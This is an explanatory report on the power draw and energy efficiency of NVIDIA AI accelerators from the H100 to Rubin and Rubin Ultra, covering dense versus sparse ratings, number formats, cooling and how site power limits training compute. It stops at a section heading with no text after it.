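# Accelerator power and energy efficiency from Hopper to Rubin, and the training compute a fixed power budget can buy by 2030

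## Power, operations and energy: the quantities involved

The energy efficiency of an AI accelerator is how much arithmetic it does per unit of electrical energy. An accelerator is a processor for machine learning calculations, most of which are multiplications of large tables of numbers. The best-known kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as those made by NVIDIA, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The research group Epoch AI lists more than 180 accelerator models, excluding ordinary central processors (CPUs).

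Companies that train large AI models install tens of thousands of accelerators at one site, and the site's electricity supply limits how many can run at once. The power draw of a single NVIDIA accelerator has risen from 700 watts for the H100 of 2022 to as much as 2,300 watts for the Rubin of 2026. Arithmetic throughput per watt has also risen, by amounts that depend heavily on how many bits each number occupies. The amount of training possible under a fixed power limit depends on both changes and on several losses between the grid and the chip.

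### Operations, power and energy

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Manufacturers usually write this as "FLOPS", but the slash keeps it from being misread as a plural. A teraFLOP (TFLOP) is 10^12 operations, a petaFLOP (PFLOP) is 10^15 and an exaFLOP is 10^18.

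Similarly, a joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill, is 3.6 million joules. A data centre's operator pays for energy, but the grid connection limits how many watts the site can draw.

Dividing an accelerator's speed by its power gives its efficiency:

(FLOP/s) ÷ (joules/s) = FLOP per joule

FLOP/s per watt and FLOP per joule are the same quantity, because a watt is one joule per second and the seconds cancel. An accelerator that does a trillion operations per second while drawing one watt does a trillion operations per joule, however long it runs.

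### How to read a rating

Both halves of that division usually come from a manufacturer's specification sheet, and each needs some care.

The power figure is the thermal design power (TDP), the level for which engineers design the chip's electricity supply and cooling. A chip's measured draw may be much lower, for example while it waits for data. NVIDIA gives the TDP of the H100 SXM, the module for dense servers, as "up to 700W (configurable)", meaning that an operator can set a lower limit. NVIDIA rates the H100 NVL, a plug-in card, at 350 to 400 watts.

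The speed figure is a theoretical peak, and NVIDIA often quotes a sparse rating, which counts skipped operations as work done. Since 2020 its chips have had a feature called 2:4 sparsity, which skips multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring values in a table are zero. Ordinary training does not meet this condition, so the right rating for it is the dense one, which does not count skipped operations. NVIDIA's page for the H100 lists a sparse rating of 1,979 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, marked with an asterisk. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) give the dense figure as 989.4 TFLOP/s in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, and remark that "no one uses" the sparse mode.

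Halving the headline number gives the dense throughput of the H100, but not of every later chip. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 50 PFLOP/s of sparse 4-bit arithmetic for inference (running a finished model) and 35 PFLOP/s of dense 4-bit arithmetic for training, a ratio of about 1.4. Patel and colleagues described the 50 as dense in March 2025, when Rubin was still on the roadmap. NVIDIA's specification now supersedes that description, but older estimates of Rubin's efficiency may still contain the error.

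The third thing to check is the number format. Epoch AI puts the trade-off simply: formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and more computation. Three formats matter for recent training:

- BF16 has 16 bits, eight of them for the exponent, which gives it a very wide range of magnitudes at modest precision. It has been the standard choice for training large models.
- FP8 has 8 bits, enough for at most 256 distinct values.
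- NVFP4 is NVIDIA's own 4-bit format. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, so small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor that restores some of the lost range.

Multiplying short numbers takes less circuitry and energy than multiplying long ones, and moving them takes less energy too. On the H100, FP8 runs at exactly twice the BF16 rate. The figure of 1,979 TFLOP/s is both the H100's sparse BF16 rating and its dense FP8 rating, so a reader can't tell from the figure alone which is meant.

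With those terms settled, the H100 makes a convenient worked example. Suppose that one chip runs at its dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s for a day, at its full 700 watts:

- Operations: 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 86,400 s ≈ 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP
- Energy: 0.7 kW × 24 h = 16.8 kWh, or about 60 million joules
- Efficiency: 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP ÷ 6.05 × 10^7 J ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule

Dividing 989 TFLOP/s by 700 watts gives the same 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, or about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation. Using the sparse rating by mistake would give 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule and double the training expected from the same electricity. Even with the correct rating, the example overstates how much training the electricity can support, because no real training run holds a chip at its peak all day and the 16.8 kWh covers only the accelerator, not the rest of the server, the network or the cooling.

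### Dies, packages and racks

"One accelerator" has become ambiguous because a GPU can now contain more than one die, or single piece of silicon. Chipmaking equipment cannot pattern a die larger than a certain size, known as the reticle limit, and NVIDIA's largest dies are close to it. To build something bigger, the company puts several dies side by side in one package, which is the unit it sells and software treats as one GPU. The H100 has one compute die, while the main data-centre products of the next generation, Blackwell, have two, as does Rubin. Part of the growth in speed and power per accelerator since 2022 therefore comes from putting more silicon in each package.

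The ambiguity also affects rack names. NVIDIA sells its largest systems as whole racks, with names that begin with NVL, after NVLink, its high-speed connection between GPUs. The number that follows is supposed to be the number of GPUs that NVLink joins. The Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 packages. When NVIDIA presented the Rubin rack in March 2025, it counted dies instead and called the rack Vera Rubin NVL144, although it still held 72 packages. In January 2026 NVIDIA went back to the name NVL72, which its employee Dion Harris explained as "just being consistent" with Blackwell, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The Vera Rubin NVL144 of 2025 and the Vera Rubin NVL72 of 2026 are the same rack, with 72 Rubin packages, 144 dies and 36 of NVIDIA's Vera CPUs.

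The rack has 72 packages, so multiplying a per-package rating by 144 gives twice its real capacity. NVIDIA's current figures for 4-bit training are consistent with this count, at 35 PFLOP/s per package and 2,520 PFLOP/s for the whole rack.

NVL numbers have also changed meaning, so each one needs a date. In the plans that Patel and colleagues described in 2025, NVL576 was a single rack for Rubin's successor, with 144 packages of four dies each. By July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), the rack with 144 packages was called the Kyber NVL144 (Kyber is its new cabinet design), and NVL576 meant a group of eight racks.

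### The generations

NVIDIA names each generation of chips after a scientist. A "G" in front of a Blackwell product number means the accelerators come with NVIDIA's Grace CPU. In Vera Rubin, Vera is the CPU and Rubin is the accelerator.

| Generation | Accelerators and systems | Compute dies per package | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100 | 1 | announced March 2022 |
| Blackwell | B200, GB200 | 2 | announced March 2024 |
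| Blackwell Ultra | B300, GB300 | 2 | announced March 2025 |
| Rubin | Rubin, Vera Rubin | 2 | launched January 2026, shipping in the second half of the year |
| Rubin Ultra | planned | 4 in the 2025 plan, reportedly now 2 | second half of 2027 |
| Feynman | planned | not public | 2028 on the roadmap of March 2025 |

Rubin is the newest generation on the market. NVIDIA (2026) launched it on 5 January and announced in its results statement of 17 November that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped".

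The Rubin Ultra row is less certain. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, wrote in June that NVIDIA had dropped the four-die package over manufacturing concerns. A week later, Tom's Hardware relayed a SemiAnalysis report that the Kyber rack would slip to 2028. NVIDIA answered, "Our roadmap is intact," and said in November that the roadmap was "on track," but did not say either time whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. The reported delay concerns the rack, so the chip could still arrive on time in racks of the present type. As of September, supply-chain sources in DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA藍圖曝AI轉向整機櫃 Rubin Ultra、Groq 3 LPX-Next 2H27接棒* (2026) still expected the chip in the second half of 2027.

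Halving the number of dies in a package halves its arithmetic throughput but also cuts its power draw roughly in half, so FLOP per joule stays about the same. An operator with a fixed power supply can make up for the lost arithmetic by installing more packages in the same number of megawatts. For such a site, FLOP per joule is therefore a more useful measure than FLOP/s per accelerator.

### From site power to training compute

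Five factors connect the electricity supply of a site to the size of the training run it can support:

**training compute = site power × share reaching accelerators × peak FLOP per joule × utilisation × time**

- Site power is the total electrical power available to the whole site, in watts.
- The share reaching accelerators is the fraction of that power left for the accelerators after cooling, power conversion, CPUs, networking and storage have taken theirs.
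- Peak FLOP per joule is the accelerator's dense rating, in the number format of the training run, divided by its power.
- Utilisation is the fraction of peak FLOP/s that the run turns into useful model arithmetic.
- Time is the length of the run in seconds.

The formula gives a result in FLOP because watts times seconds are joules, joules times FLOP per joule are FLOP, and the other two factors are fractions without units. The H100 example above is the same calculation with a power of 700 watts and both fractions set to 1.

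The number of accelerators cancels out of the calculation. A site with power P, of which a share s reaches accelerators that each use power W, can run P × s ÷ W of them. If each has a peak speed of R, the site's peak speed is P × s × R ÷ W, where R ÷ W is the peak FLOP per joule. This works only if W is the same in both the share and the efficiency figure. If the efficiency figure assumes 700 watts per H100, the share must also count each H100 at 700 watts, even when a job draws only 600. Using measured draw in one factor and TDP in the other gives an accelerator count that the site could not support or that would leave capacity idle.

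The factors are multiplied together, so errors in them compound. For an H100, using the sparse rating instead of the dense one doubles the estimate, and using the FP8 rating for a run in BF16 doubles it again.

### Why site power is the limit

The formula starts from site power because, for the largest clusters in the United States, power is now harder to get quickly than chips. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI plans to train new models, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at peak. It argues that the country has enough energy, but that connecting new data centres and power plants to the grid is slow because the grid operator must first study how each one would change the flow of power. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. *Power is probably the forever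 bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) cites a similar Goldman Sachs figure of about five years from application to commercial operation. At that pace, a plant whose owner applied when the H100 appeared would start up in 2027, the year Rubin Ultra is due.

Chip supply is growing faster than power supply. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026, while Goldman expects global data-centre power demand to rise 170% from 2025 to 2030, or about 22% a year. The comparison is rough, since revenue also reflects prices and the forecast covers data centres of every kind, but the gap is wide. Chips are still scarce too. A company that pays for its own generators can also avoid part of the wait for a grid connection.

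NVIDIA now tailors its marketing to buyers who are short of power. It publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt site alongside those for the chip and the rack, and it advertises up to ten times as many "tokens per megawatt" for Vera Rubin as for the GB200 rack (tokens are the fragments of text a model processes). Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, interprets this pitch to mean that electricity has replaced silicon as the scarce resource. The unit is short for tokens per second per megawatt, which equals tokens per megajoule. The tenfold figure comes from inference with one model, so it cannot replace peak FLOP per joule in an estimate of training compute.

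## Why each new accelerator draws more power

NVIDIA publishes power ratings for its accelerators through Blackwell Ultra. The maximum is 700 watts for Hopper, 1,200 for Blackwell and 1,400 for Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a carbon-footprint sheet, lists a lower limit of 1,000 watts for the B200 sold for eight-GPU servers.

NVIDIA's specification tables for Rubin don't list power, so the later figures come from analysts. SemiAnalysis's *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives Rubin a maximum of 2,300 watts and a more power-efficient setting of 1,800 watts. DIGITIMES's *AI伺服器功率密度攀升 800V DC與垂直供電重塑電源架構* (2026) puts Rubin Ultra at 3,600 watts.

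| Accelerator | Compute dies | TDP per package | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 700 W | NVIDIA |
| B200 | 2 | 1,000 W | NVIDIA |
| Blackwell GPU in the GB200 | 2 | 1,200 W | NVIDIA |
| B300 | 2 | up to 1,400 W | NVIDIA |
| Rubin | 2 | 1,800 to 2,300 W | analysts (Chu and colleagues) |
| Rubin Ultra | 2 or 4 | about 3,600 W | analysts (DIGITIMES) |

NVIDIA's product page *DGX Rubin NVL8* lists about 24 kilowatts for a complete server with eight Rubin GPUs. If each GPU drew 2,300 watts, the eight would use 18.4 kilowatts and leave 5.6 for two CPUs, the networking and everything else. At 1,800 watts each, they would leave 9.6 kilowatts, which seems a lot for the same parts. The higher power rating therefore fits better, though the page gives only the server's total.

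### How a chip turns electricity into heat

Practically all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and most of the heat comes from switching. A transistor and the wires attached to it store a little electric charge. Each time a circuit goes from 0 to 1 and back, it fills and empties that store, at a cost in energy equal to the capacitance (the charge stored per volt) times the square of the voltage. Adding this up over the whole chip gives its dynamic power:

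**dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency**

Activity is the fraction of the circuitry that switches in a clock cycle, capacitance is the total for the chip, and frequency is the number of clock cycles per second. An idle chip has low activity, which is one reason measured draw can fall far below the TDP.

Voltage has the largest effect because dynamic power is proportional to its square, so cutting voltage by 10% cuts dynamic power by 19%. But a designer can't choose voltage and frequency independently, since transistors switch faster at a higher voltage and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of the clock speed, and a chip with a 10% faster clock draws 33% more power. The cube is a rule of thumb, and the real relation varies over a chip's operating range.

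The rest of the heat comes from leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. Leakage power is the voltage times this current, and the chip draws it whenever it is on, even when idle. Leakage also grows with temperature, so a hotter chip draws more power for the same work.

### Why smaller transistors stopped saving power

For about three decades, chipmakers could pack in more transistors without adding watts. The rule behind this is Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974. Suppose that a new manufacturing process shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4, and that the voltage falls by the same factor:

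- Capacitance per transistor falls by a factor of 1.4.
- Voltage squared falls by a factor of 2.
- Frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4, because a smaller transistor switches faster.
- Power per transistor falls by half, since the changes in capacitance and frequency cancel.

Each transistor now also takes half the area, so twice as many fit on a die of the same size. The die runs faster but draws the same power.

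The scheme works only while the supply voltage keeps falling, and in the mid-2000s it nearly stopped falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to stay well above that threshold for the chip to be fast. Lowering the supply voltage further therefore meant lowering the threshold too, which makes leakage grow exponentially. At room temperature, leakage rises tenfold for about every 60 millivolts, even in an ideal conventional transistor. Designers could not accept much more leakage, so supply voltages settled not far below one volt, where they remain. DIGITIMES describes the core voltage of AI accelerators as locked below one volt while their power climbs into the thousands of watts.

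If the voltage stays constant, the same shrink leaves power per transistor unchanged when the clock runs 1.4 times as fast, so a die with twice as many transistors draws twice the power. With the clock speed unchanged, the die still draws 1.4 times as much power as before.

Blackwell and Rubin are a fair test of this because both have two compute dies close to the reticle limit. TSMC makes Blackwell on its 4NP process and Rubin on N3P, a 3-nanometre process (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*). The transistor count rose 62%, from 208 billion to 336 billion, which corresponds to a linear shrink of 1.27 (the square root of 1.62). Dennard scaling would then predict a clock about 27% faster and no change in power.

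The clock did almost exactly that, rising 25% from 1.90 gigahertz for Blackwell to 2.38 for Rubin, according to Chu and colleagues. Power rose above the GB200's 1,200 watts. With the voltage held constant, the same arithmetic gives 1.62 × 1,200, or about 1,940 watts, which is within the analysts' range for Rubin. The agreement is partly luck, since the calculation treats the package as uniform logic and ignores the memory. Still, the old rule's forecast would have been at least 600 watts too low.

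### More silicon, then more power per die

Dividing each package's rating by its number of compute dies shows that the increase had two different causes.

| Package | Transistors | Watts per compute die | Watts per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 billion | 700 | 8.8 |
| B200 | 208 billion | 500 | 4.8 |
| Blackwell GPU in the GB200 | 208 billion | 600 | 5.8 |
| B300 | 208 billion | 700 | 6.7 |
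| Rubin | 336 billion | 900 to 1,150 | 5.4 to 6.8 |

The division assigns all the package's power, including what the memory uses, to the compute dies, so it overstates the heat they produce.

Blackwell accelerators draw more power than Hopper ones because they have two dies instead of one. No Blackwell version draws more power per die than the H100, and the B200 draws 200 watts less per die. NVIDIA had few other ways to add transistors, because the H100's die was already close to the maximum size and Blackwell's TSMC 4NP process is similar to the H100's 4N process. Two dies at a moderate voltage can also do more work per watt than one die at a high voltage.

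From Blackwell to Rubin, the number of dies stayed at two, and the power per die rose by 50% to 92% over the GB200. Part of the increase powers additional hardware on each die. A GPU consists of many copies of one block of arithmetic circuitry, called the streaming multiprocessor. Chu and colleagues count 224 of these in Rubin, up from 160 in Blackwell. Combined with a faster clock, this gives Rubin 75% more multiprocessor cycles per second. NVIDIA also doubled the width of the matrix units inside each multiprocessor for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, though not for 16-bit, so more circuitry can switch in each cycle.

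Power per transistor has both risen and fallen over these generations. Rubin draws less power per transistor than the GPU in the GB200 when it runs at 1,800 watts, and more when it runs at 2,300 watts. New manufacturing processes still save energy, but NVIDIA has more than offset the saving by adding transistors and raising clock speeds.

Blackwell Ultra's power rating is 200 watts higher than Blackwell's, although both packages have 208 billion transistors from the same TSMC process, and NVIDIA lists the same memory bandwidth and link speed for both. In Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA raised the peak rate of dense 4-bit arithmetic by half and the memory capacity from 192 to 288 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that NVIDIA reduced 8-bit integer and 64-bit performance to achieve the faster 4-bit arithmetic. Since the transistor count did not change,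 the extra power must go to some mix of higher activity, more memory and higher voltage or clocks, but NVIDIA does not give the proportions.

### Faster memory and faster links

Accelerators keep their working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the compute dies in the same package. HBM's peak bandwidth has risen faster than the accelerators' power ratings, from 3.35 terabytes per second in the H100 to 8 in Blackwell and 22 in Rubin.

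Moving a bit between memory and processor charges and discharges a wire, which usually takes a few picojoules (trillionths of a joule). At an assumed 3 picojoules per bit, full-speed traffic would take about 80 watts in the H100, 190 in Blackwell and 530 in Rubin. The true increase is probably smaller, because newer memory tends to use less energy per bit. Even so, by this estimate memory probably accounts for a few hundred of Rubin's watts.

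NVIDIA increased Rubin's memory bandwidth by adopting the new HBM4 standard, which doubles the number of wires per stack, and by asking its suppliers to run each wire at 10.8 billion transfers per second, faster than the standard specifies. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues reported that the suppliers were struggling to reach that speed, and predicted that the earliest units would ship with bandwidth closer to 20 terabytes per second.

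Links to other chips have sped up too. NVLink went from 900 gigabytes per second per GPU in Hopper to 1,800 in Blackwell, and NVIDIA gives 3,600 for Rubin. The connection between GPU and CPU doubled to 1,800 gigabytes per second. These links carry much less data than the memory does, but sending a bit off the package and across a rack takes more energy than sending it to a memory stack a few millimetres away. A package with two compute dies also needs a link between them, which in Blackwell carries 10 terabytes per second.

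Some of this power isn't used directly for arithmetic, but it helps keep the arithmetic units busy. A chip with more multiprocessors but the old memory would spend more of its time waiting for data.

### How Rubin's rating rose before launch

NVIDIA reportedly raised Rubin's power rating by 500 watts late in its development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, NVIDIA originally announced 1,800 watts and some observers had expected 2,500, but the investment bank KeyBanc reported that NVIDIA had set the rating at 2,300.

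NVIDIA reportedly raised the limit to make Rubin clearly faster than AMD's rival Instinct MI455X, which was expected to run at about 1,700 watts. This account is unofficial, and Tom's Hardware had asked NVIDIA to confirm it. Rubin's memory bandwidth also rose, from the 13 terabytes per second NVIDIA advertised in March 2025 to 22 in its current specification. Chu and colleagues write that NVIDIA asked for faster HBM4 after that announcement to catch up with AMD. There is good evidence that NVIDIA raised Rubin's specifications after announcing them, but weaker evidence for why it raised the power limit.

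Tom's Hardware suggests that an extra 500 watts could let a chip whose design is already finished sustain higher clocks, throttle less (slow down automatically to stay within a limit) and run its memory and links faster. It also lists better manufacturing yield as a possible benefit. Dies from the same production line differ slightly, and some need a higher voltage to reach the intended clock. Under a tight power limit, NVIDIA would have to discard those dies or sell them as slower parts, while a looser limit lets it sell more of them at full speed.

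Chu and colleagues explain that the 1,800-watt figure remains as Max-Q, one of two standard power settings in Rubin's software. The other, Max-P, is 2,300 watts. Earlier rumours had treated the two settings as separate products. Operators can also set other limits up to the maximum, so the power supply and cooling need to handle at most 2,300 watts per Rubin package, and many packages will run below that.

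### Getting the heat out

How hard a chip is to cool depends on its power per unit of area as well as its total power. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, according to the hardware database TechPowerUp, so 700 watts comes to about 86 watts per square centimetre. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each Rubin die at around 800 square millimetres, which gives 113 to 144 watts per square centimetre. A 2,000-watt cooking ring 21 centimetres across produces about 6 watts per square centimetre. The chip averages are somewhat too high, because the memory produces part of the heat, but the busiest spots on a die run well above the average.

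Heat flows from the die to the coolant through a stack of materials, each of which resists it a little. The temperatures obey a simple relation:

**die temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance**

Thermal resistance is the temperature rise per watt. If a die goes from 700 to 1,150 watts and neither the coolant nor the die may change temperature, the resistance of the whole stack has to fall by 39%. NVIDIA has redesigned most of the stack for Rubin, as Chu and colleagues describe:

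- The heat spreader, a metal lid that evens out hot spots, now consists of two separate lids. A stiffener next to it keeps the large package from warping.
- Between the lid and the cold plate is a liquid metal based on indium, which fills the microscopic gaps between the two surfaces and conducts heat much better than ordinary thermal paste. Liquid metal corrodes copper, so both surfaces have a layer of gold.
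- The cold plate is a metal block with coolant running through fine channels. NVIDIA has reduced the spacing of the channels from 150 to 100 micrometres, so half as many again fit in the same width and the coolant touches more metal.

Finer channels resist the flow of coolant more and clog more easily, but the flow must still be high enough to carry away all the heat. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), an article for NVIDIA's blog, describes coolant that enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. With a rise of 10 degrees and a mixture of three parts water to one part propylene glycol, removing 2,300 watts of heat from each package takes about 3.5 litres of coolant a minute.

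The warm coolant makes the chip designer's job harder because every degree added to the coolant narrows the temperature margin between coolant and die. NVIDIA accepts this because warm coolant saves a great deal of energy elsewhere in the data centre. Parker writes that the cold plates still keep the chips within their validated temperature limits at full performance.

Air cooling reaches its limit at much lower power. *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions*, a brochure from the server maker Supermicro, lists an air-cooled machine whose B300 GPUs have a TDP of 1,100 watts, 300 below NVIDIA's maximum for the chip. A chip's power rating can therefore depend as much on the server around it as on the silicon. Rubin systems use liquid to cool every component. "Once the watts per chip crossed a certain level, liquid cooling became mandatory," Richard Whitmore, the head of the cooling company Motivair, says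 in Parker's article.

### What sets the ceiling

Temperature is the most immediate limit. A die that gets too hot wears out faster and leaks more current, and the leakage produces more heat. Better cooling can therefore make the same silicon run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C* reports the cold-plate maker's claim that its product lowers Rubin's temperature by 10°C and can raise performance by 15%. According to the same article, large data-centre operators are considering GPUs without the lid, which would remove a layer of thermal resistance but also the protection the lid gives.

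Electric current is the other limit inside the package, and it follows from the end of Dennard scaling. Drawing 2,300 watts at one volt takes 2,300 amperes, and core voltage is below one volt, so the actual current is higher. Because the heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, Rubin's circuit board takes in power at 50 volts and steps it down to 12 volts, then to about 1 volt close to the chip. Chu and colleagues calculate that supplying the 4,800-watt board with 96 amperes at 50 volts loses one-seventeenth as much power as supplying it with 400 amperes at 12 volts.

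The last few centimetres still have to carry the full current at low voltage. DIGITIMES expects server makers to turn to vertical power delivery, which puts the final converters underneath the processor to shorten the current's path. Chipmakers are working on the same problem inside the die. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Rubin* (2026) reports that Intel, TSMC and Samsung are all adopting backside power, which moves the supply wiring to the back of the silicon, away from the signal wires.

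Neither limit sets a fixed cap on the watts per package, because a package with more dies has more area for taking in current and giving off heat. With four compute dies, Rubin Ultra's 3,600 watts would be 900 watts per die, the same as Rubin at its lower setting. But in April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a report that manufacturing plans were still for two dies, and similar reports followed in June. Two dies would draw 1,800 watts each, or about 225 watts per square centimetre if they are the size of Rubin's.

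That would be a much larger jump in heat density than any so far, and it seems more likely that the 3,600-watt figure describes the four-die design. However, the analysts have not lowered their figures. In October, months after those reports, DIGITIMES still expected 3,500 to 4,000 watts for products of Rubin Ultra's class. Rubin Ultra's cooling was still under discussion at the end of that month, when *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) compared 0.1-millimetre channels with vapour chambers, which are sealed plates in which a liquid boils over the hot spots and condenses where the metal is cooler.

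## Operations per watt from Hopper to Rubin, by number format

At its full 2,300 watts, a Rubin package draws 3.3 times as much power as an H100. It does 8.8 times as much 8-bit arithmetic but only 4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. Nearly all of the 16-bit gain per watt came with Blackwell.

### Dense peak ratings divided by power

The table divides each accelerator's dense peak speed by its power rating. One TFLOP/s per watt equals one trillion FLOP per joule.

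| Accelerator | Power | Dense peak in PFLOP/s (BF16 / FP8 / NVFP4) | BF16, TFLOP/s per watt | FP8, TFLOP/s per watt | NVFP4, TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 0.99 / 1.98 / none | 1.4 | 2.8 | none |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2.25 / 4.5 / 9 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 2.5 / 5 / 10 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 2.5 / 5 / 15 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin, Max-P | 2,300 W | 4 / 17.5 / 35 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
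| Rubin, Max-Q | 1,800 W | 4 / 17.5 / 35 | at most 2.2 | at most 9.7 | at most 19.4 |

The speeds come from NVIDIA's specification pages, as do the power ratings up to the GB300. The two power figures for Rubin come from Chu and colleagues.

NVIDIA's tables mix sparse and dense speeds, so copying them takes some care. For the GB200, a board with two GPUs, NVIDIA lists 10 PFLOP/s of BF16. That figure is sparse, so the dense rating of one GPU is 2.5 PFLOP/s. Rubin's BF16 figure is already dense. For the full racks, NVIDIA lists 360 PFLOP/s of BF16 for the GB200 and 288 for Rubin, which makes the Rubin rack look slower, although its dense speed is higher than the GB200 rack's 180. Rounding matters much less. An H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) rounds the sparse BF16 rating from 1,979 to 2,000 TFLOP/s, which changes the efficiency by 1%.

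Sixteen-bit efficiency rose by 47% from the H100 to the GB200 and has risen little since. At 2,300 watts, Rubin is 17% less efficient than the GB200, and at 1,800 watts it is at most 7% more efficient. The B200, a Blackwell part with a lower power limit than the GB200, does 2.25 TFLOP/s per watt, slightly more than Rubin at either wattage. The GB300 is 14% less efficient than the GB200 in both BF16 and FP8, because NVIDIA kept those speeds the same and raised the power limit by 200 watts. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the extra power goes to the larger memory stacks.

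At peak, Rubin performs 1.8 to 2.3 times as many FP8 operations per joule as the GB200. The gain in NVFP4 is the same over the GB200 but only 1.4 to 1.8 times over the GB300, which already had faster 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200.

The largest gains come from changing format and chip together. Moving from BF16 on the H100 to NVFP4 on Rubin at full power gives 10.8 times as many peak operations per joule. Better hardware for the same format accounts for a factor of 1.2, and the switch from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 8.8. Only training runs that can tolerate 4-bit numbers benefit from the second factor.

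The values for Rubin at 1,800 watts are upper bounds because they assume the peak speed at the top clock, which that power limit may not allow. Chu and colleagues report that going to 2,300 watts adds proportionally less performance than power, so efficiency should be better at 1,800 watts. The values at 2,300 watts are therefore lower bounds on efficiency at 1,800, provided that Rubin reaches its rated peak at 2,300. This puts the true BF16 figure at 1,800 watts between 1.7 and 2.2.

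The same caution applies to other low-power parts. NVIDIA rates the H100 NVL card at 1,671 TFLOP/s of sparse BF16, or about 835 dense. At the card's 350 to 400 watts, that is 2.1 to 2.4 TFLOP/s per watt, as good as Rubin. But a card with so little power may have to slow its clock during long matrix multiplications, so it probably can't sustain its rated speed.

### More multiprocessors and wider tensor cores

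Nearly all the rated speed in these formats comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. Both Blackwell and Rubin have four in each streaming multiprocessor. A tensor core's basic step is the multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It counts as two FLOP, so the peak speed of the chip is:

**peak FLOP/s = multiprocessors × multiply-adds per multiprocessor per clock cycle × 2 × clock frequency**

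Chu and colleagues put the width of Rubin's tensor cores at 32,768 4-bit multiply-adds per multiprocessor per cycle, twice Blackwell's. Blackwell does a quarter as many in BF16, and that width has not changed. Together with the multiprocessor counts and clocks from the same analysis, this gives:

- Blackwell in NVFP4: 160 × 16,384 × 2 × 1.90 GHz ≈ 10.0 PFLOP/s
- Rubin in NVFP4: 224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 GHz ≈ 34.9 PFLOP/s
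- Rubin in BF16: 224 × 4,096 × 2 × 2.38 GHz ≈ 4.4 PFLOP/s

The NVFP4 results match NVIDIA's ratings of 10 and 35. Rubin's extra multiprocessors and faster clock together increase throughput by a factor of 1.75, and doubling the width raises that factor to 3.5 for the 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

In BF16, the expected gain is a factor of 1.75, but NVIDIA's rating of 4 PFLOP/s is only 1.6 times Blackwell's 2.5. Rounding could explain the gap, and so could a lower clock speed in 16-bit work, since 2.18 GHz would give exactly 4 PFLOP/s. Either way, Rubin at full power is less efficient in BF16 than the GB200, because even the expected 4.4 PFLOP/s would give it only 1.9 TFLOP/s per watt.

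Rubin's extra width is along the K dimension, which is the number of products summed to produce each entry in a matrix product. A tensor core computes this sum in slices. NVIDIA doubled the number of products in each slice, so a calculation that takes four steps along K on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. The number of running totals stays the same, and each receives twice as many products per cycle. This suits large models split across many GPUs, because each GPU computes a smaller piece of the output but the sums behind each entry often remain long.

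Blackwell Ultra had already made part of this change in 4-bit arithmetic. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives the K dimension as 96 for its instructions and 128 for Rubin's new ones. Rubin doubled Blackwell's K dimension, so Blackwell's must be 64. These values explain the GB300's 50% gain in NVFP4 and why Rubin's lead over it is smaller in that format than in FP8.

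The rise in power per package, a factor of 1.5 to 1.9, roughly offsets a 16-bit gain of 1.6 but not a gain of 3.5. NVIDIA could have widened the 16-bit path as well, but that would have taken more silicon and power. Chu and colleagues interpret NVIDIA's choice not to widen it as a bet that most training and inference will move to FP8 and FP4.

### Why a shorter format costs less energy

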